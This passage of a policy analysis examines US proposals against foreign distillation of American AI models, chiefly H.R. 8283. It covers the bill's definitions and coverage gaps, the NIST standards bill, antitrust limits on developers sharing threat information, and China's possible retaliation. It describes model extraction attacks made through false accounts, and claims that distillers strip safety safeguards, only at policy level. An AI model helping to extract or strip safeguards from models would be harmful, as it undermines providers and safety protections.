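Blocking a Chinese laboratory would also affect more Americans. Just Security warns that this would disrupt payments and hosting, and would raise difficult questions for American companies that have built products on the laboratory's published weights. Anysphere, for example, built Composer 2 on a Moonshot model. If the government blocked Moonshot, companies like Anysphere would need to know whether they could keep using weights they had already downloaded.

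IAPS also suggests using a 2022 law that provides sanctions for significant theft of trade secrets. A model's ordinary answers may not be trade secrets, so IAPS proposes that Congress deem any company to have taken part in such theft if the government identifies it as a distiller. The sanctions would then be available without a court deciding whether the answers were secret.

### How H.R. 8283 would work

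The main bill is H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives on 15 April. The House Foreign Affairs Committee amended the bill to put the Commerce Department in charge instead of the State Department, then approved it 43 to 0.

Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the department would have to determine which foreign companies had carried out "model extraction attacks" on closed American models. The bill defines such an attack as using queries to extract a model's capabilities without authorisation in order to train or improve another model. The copier must also have evaded access controls, used false or unauthorised credentials, or broken terms that specifically forbid training on the model's outputs.

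The government could infer the copier's purpose from circumstances such as the volume of queries, coordinated accounts, or queries that match another model's development schedule. It would not have to prove that the answers improved the other model, the hardest part of the accusations to establish.

The department would publish the offenders' names on an "AI Model Extraction Attackers List". The officials who manage the Entity List would vote on whether to add companies to it, and the president could freeze their assets. Criminal penalties would apply to violating the freeze, not to distillation.

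The bill's timetable limits its effect on the campaigns that prompted it. The compulsory vote covers only companies identified for attacks after the first assessment is complete, yet the vote is due 30 days after the deadline for that assessment. The public list covers attacks in the past year. A campaign that ended in early 2026 might therefore lead to neither a vote nor a public listing, although the president could still freeze the company's assets and the Commerce Department could use its existing powers.

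The definitions also produce some uneven results:

| Conduct | Would the bill cover it? |
|---|---|
| A Chinese laboratory queries Claude through false accounts and trains on the answers | Yes |
| It forwards its own customers' requests to Claude and trains on the answers | Yes |
| It buys existing records of other people's conversations with Claude | Probably not, because the laboratory sent no queries |
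| It trains on the published model of a company that distilled Claude | Probably not |
| A foreign university openly trains a small model on answers, against the provider's terms | Yes |
| An American company distils an American rival | No |

The public list includes anyone who "directed" an attack, so a laboratory that ordered new conversations from a reseller would be easier to list than one that bought old logs. The bill also covers account suppliers, but only foreign ones that help companies get around a provider's location restrictions. That definition excludes American resellers.

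### The defence bill and other proposals

In June, Huizenga tried to attach his bill to what was apparently the House's draft of the annual defence bill, offering the text as an *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026). By mid-October, the House had passed its defence bill and a Senate committee had approved another version, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026).

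Lau and colleagues' account of the negotiations, published on 1 December, names four bills on chips and related exports that lawmakers wanted to add to the final text, but H.R. 8283 is not among them. Their list may be incomplete, so a distillation clause remains possible. In *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, published on 15 November, Hansen (2026) still urged Congress to pass H.R. 8283. A new Congress takes office in January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.

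The AI Cyber Defense Act is milder. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, work with companies to define distillation attacks and write voluntary standards for detecting and preventing them, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. NIST would have to begin within 180 days but would have no deadline for finishing the standards. The standards could help small developers that can't afford to design their own defences, but would do little against a copier who can already get past the largest companies' defences.

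The CHINA FIREWALL Act would ban Chinese open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. This would shrink the market for Chinese developers that copy American models, but because the Act would not require proof of copying, it would also penalise those that had never queried an American model.

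### What the House committees recommended

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China grouped their November recommendations under five headings. They want the United States to build an alternative to Chinese open models, find out which models American systems are running, share threat information, penalise illicit extraction, and set lasting rules with its allies. Of the report's 12 pages of recommendations, about five cover threat information and defences and about one covers penalties. Yeni Şafak reported in its headline that lawmakers had urged a ban on Chinese AI models in American systems.

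The committees' chairmen compare these models with telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later spent $5 billion to remove from American networks. They argue that models will be harder to trace than the equipment, because a company can download one, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product. An inventory would help trace models whether or not their developers had copied other models. A competitive American open model might do more than sanctions to reduce demand for copies, since the committees found that companies choose Chinese models largely for their price and performance.

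### Warning a competitor

A reseller that loses its Claude accounts can open new ones with OpenAI, so developers have good reason to warn each other. They share some information through the Frontier Model Forum. But according to Just Security, Bloomberg reported in April that they shared little about distillation because they were unsure what antitrust law allowed.

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, including some exchanges of information. A Just Security article predicts that courts would accept a narrow exchange about fake accounts or new attack methods, because they would weigh its benefits against any harm to competition. Each exchange still needs its own legal analysis, which slows cautious companies. The article's author works for the Law Reform Institute, which has asked the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission for joint guidance. The agencies issued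 a similar statement on cybersecurity information in 2014, and Congress put that position into law the following year.

H.R. 8283 would create a confidential channel from developers to the Commerce Department. IAPS points out that the bill does not resolve the antitrust and privacy questions about developers cooperating with each other.

Any legal protection for information sharing between companies should cover details such as stolen card numbers and suspicious network addresses, which reveal little about a rival's business. It should not cover a common list of banned customers, because a start-up or researcher that one company had flagged by mistake might lose access to every leading model. Each company should make its own decisions about customers.

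### China's response

Chinese officials defend distillation as standard practice but have said they are open to acting against intellectual property theft, so China and the United States might agree on some measures against the use of stolen payment cards and false identities. To find out whether China would act, the US government would have to give it account and payment records that it has not published.

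Beijing has also threatened to retaliate. AsiaOne reported one threat in July over possible American investigations, and Global Times reported another after the September advisory. China has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, according to the House committees. Such restrictions would hurt American companies that depend on new versions, but they could keep using weights they had already downloaded. The administration's reluctance to list DeepSeek suggests that concern about China's reaction already affects its decisions.

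Just Security argues that leaving sanctions to the president's discretion is useful because he can offer to withhold them if the copying stops. The offer works only if Chinese companies believe he might impose sanctions, and the delay over DeepSeek gives them some reason to doubt it.

### The arguments for and against

Supporters of new penalties worry foremost that distillation will reduce investment. Johnson (2026) reports in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* that one sponsor of the AI Cyber Defense Act called staying ahead "incredibly expensive" and said distillation rewards stealing over innovation. The concern is reasonable, but nobody has shown how much distillation has reduced investment, and American developers' spending was still growing quickly in 2026.

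They also see distillation as a way around export controls. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group, says H.R. 8283 would close a loophole that lets China distil American models instead of training its own. A copier needs fewer chips if it can skip much of the trial and error of reinforcement learning, but it still needs a capable starting model. Distillation therefore weakens chip controls without making them useless.

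The third concern is safety. Kratsios wrote that distillation lets copiers "deliberately strip security protocols" from the models they make, according to ASIS International. Surrogates may lack safeguards, but the House committees say anyone can remove the safeguards from Zhipu's published model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, and the same problem affects open models whose developers did not copy anyone. Penalties for distillation would at most delay some of these models. Hansen values such a delay because it would give American developers more time to make their own models safe.

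Many objections to H.R. 8283 concern how it defines the offence. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill but objects that it relies on terms of service, which differ between companies and often forbid fairly harmless conduct. A provider could change which foreign companies the government may sanction by rewriting its terms. A large company could use that power to protect itself from competition.

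Maldonado would instead require both intentional account fraud and a systematic effort to extract a model's capabilities. This would cover most of the campaigns alleged in 2026 and exclude a university team that used its own name. She also wants explicit protection for open-source development, academic research and security testing.

Officials would probably rely on what AI companies told them when deciding whom to put on the public list, and the bill forbids publishing a company's confidential information without its permission. A foreign business could therefore appear on the list without knowing what evidence it had to rebut. Maldonado proposes a public summary of the evidence for each name. That seems a modest requirement, given that even the September advisory contained inconsistent dates.

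Penalties also burden companies that have copied nothing. Just Security expects American cloud companies and model platforms to have to run extra checks on customers who might have links to a listed laboratory. It recommends transition periods and licences to limit the disruption.

Maldonado's narrower definition would not cover a laboratory that buys old chatbot conversations, because the buyer has committed no account fraud. Congress could extend the bill to anyone who knowingly buys answers that a reseller obtained by fraud. Proving what the buyer knew would be difficult, but without that requirement the ban could catch researchers who download public collections of chatbot conversations. Even the extended bill would not cover a developer that trains on another company's published model, whose answers may pass on skills learned from Claude or GPT.
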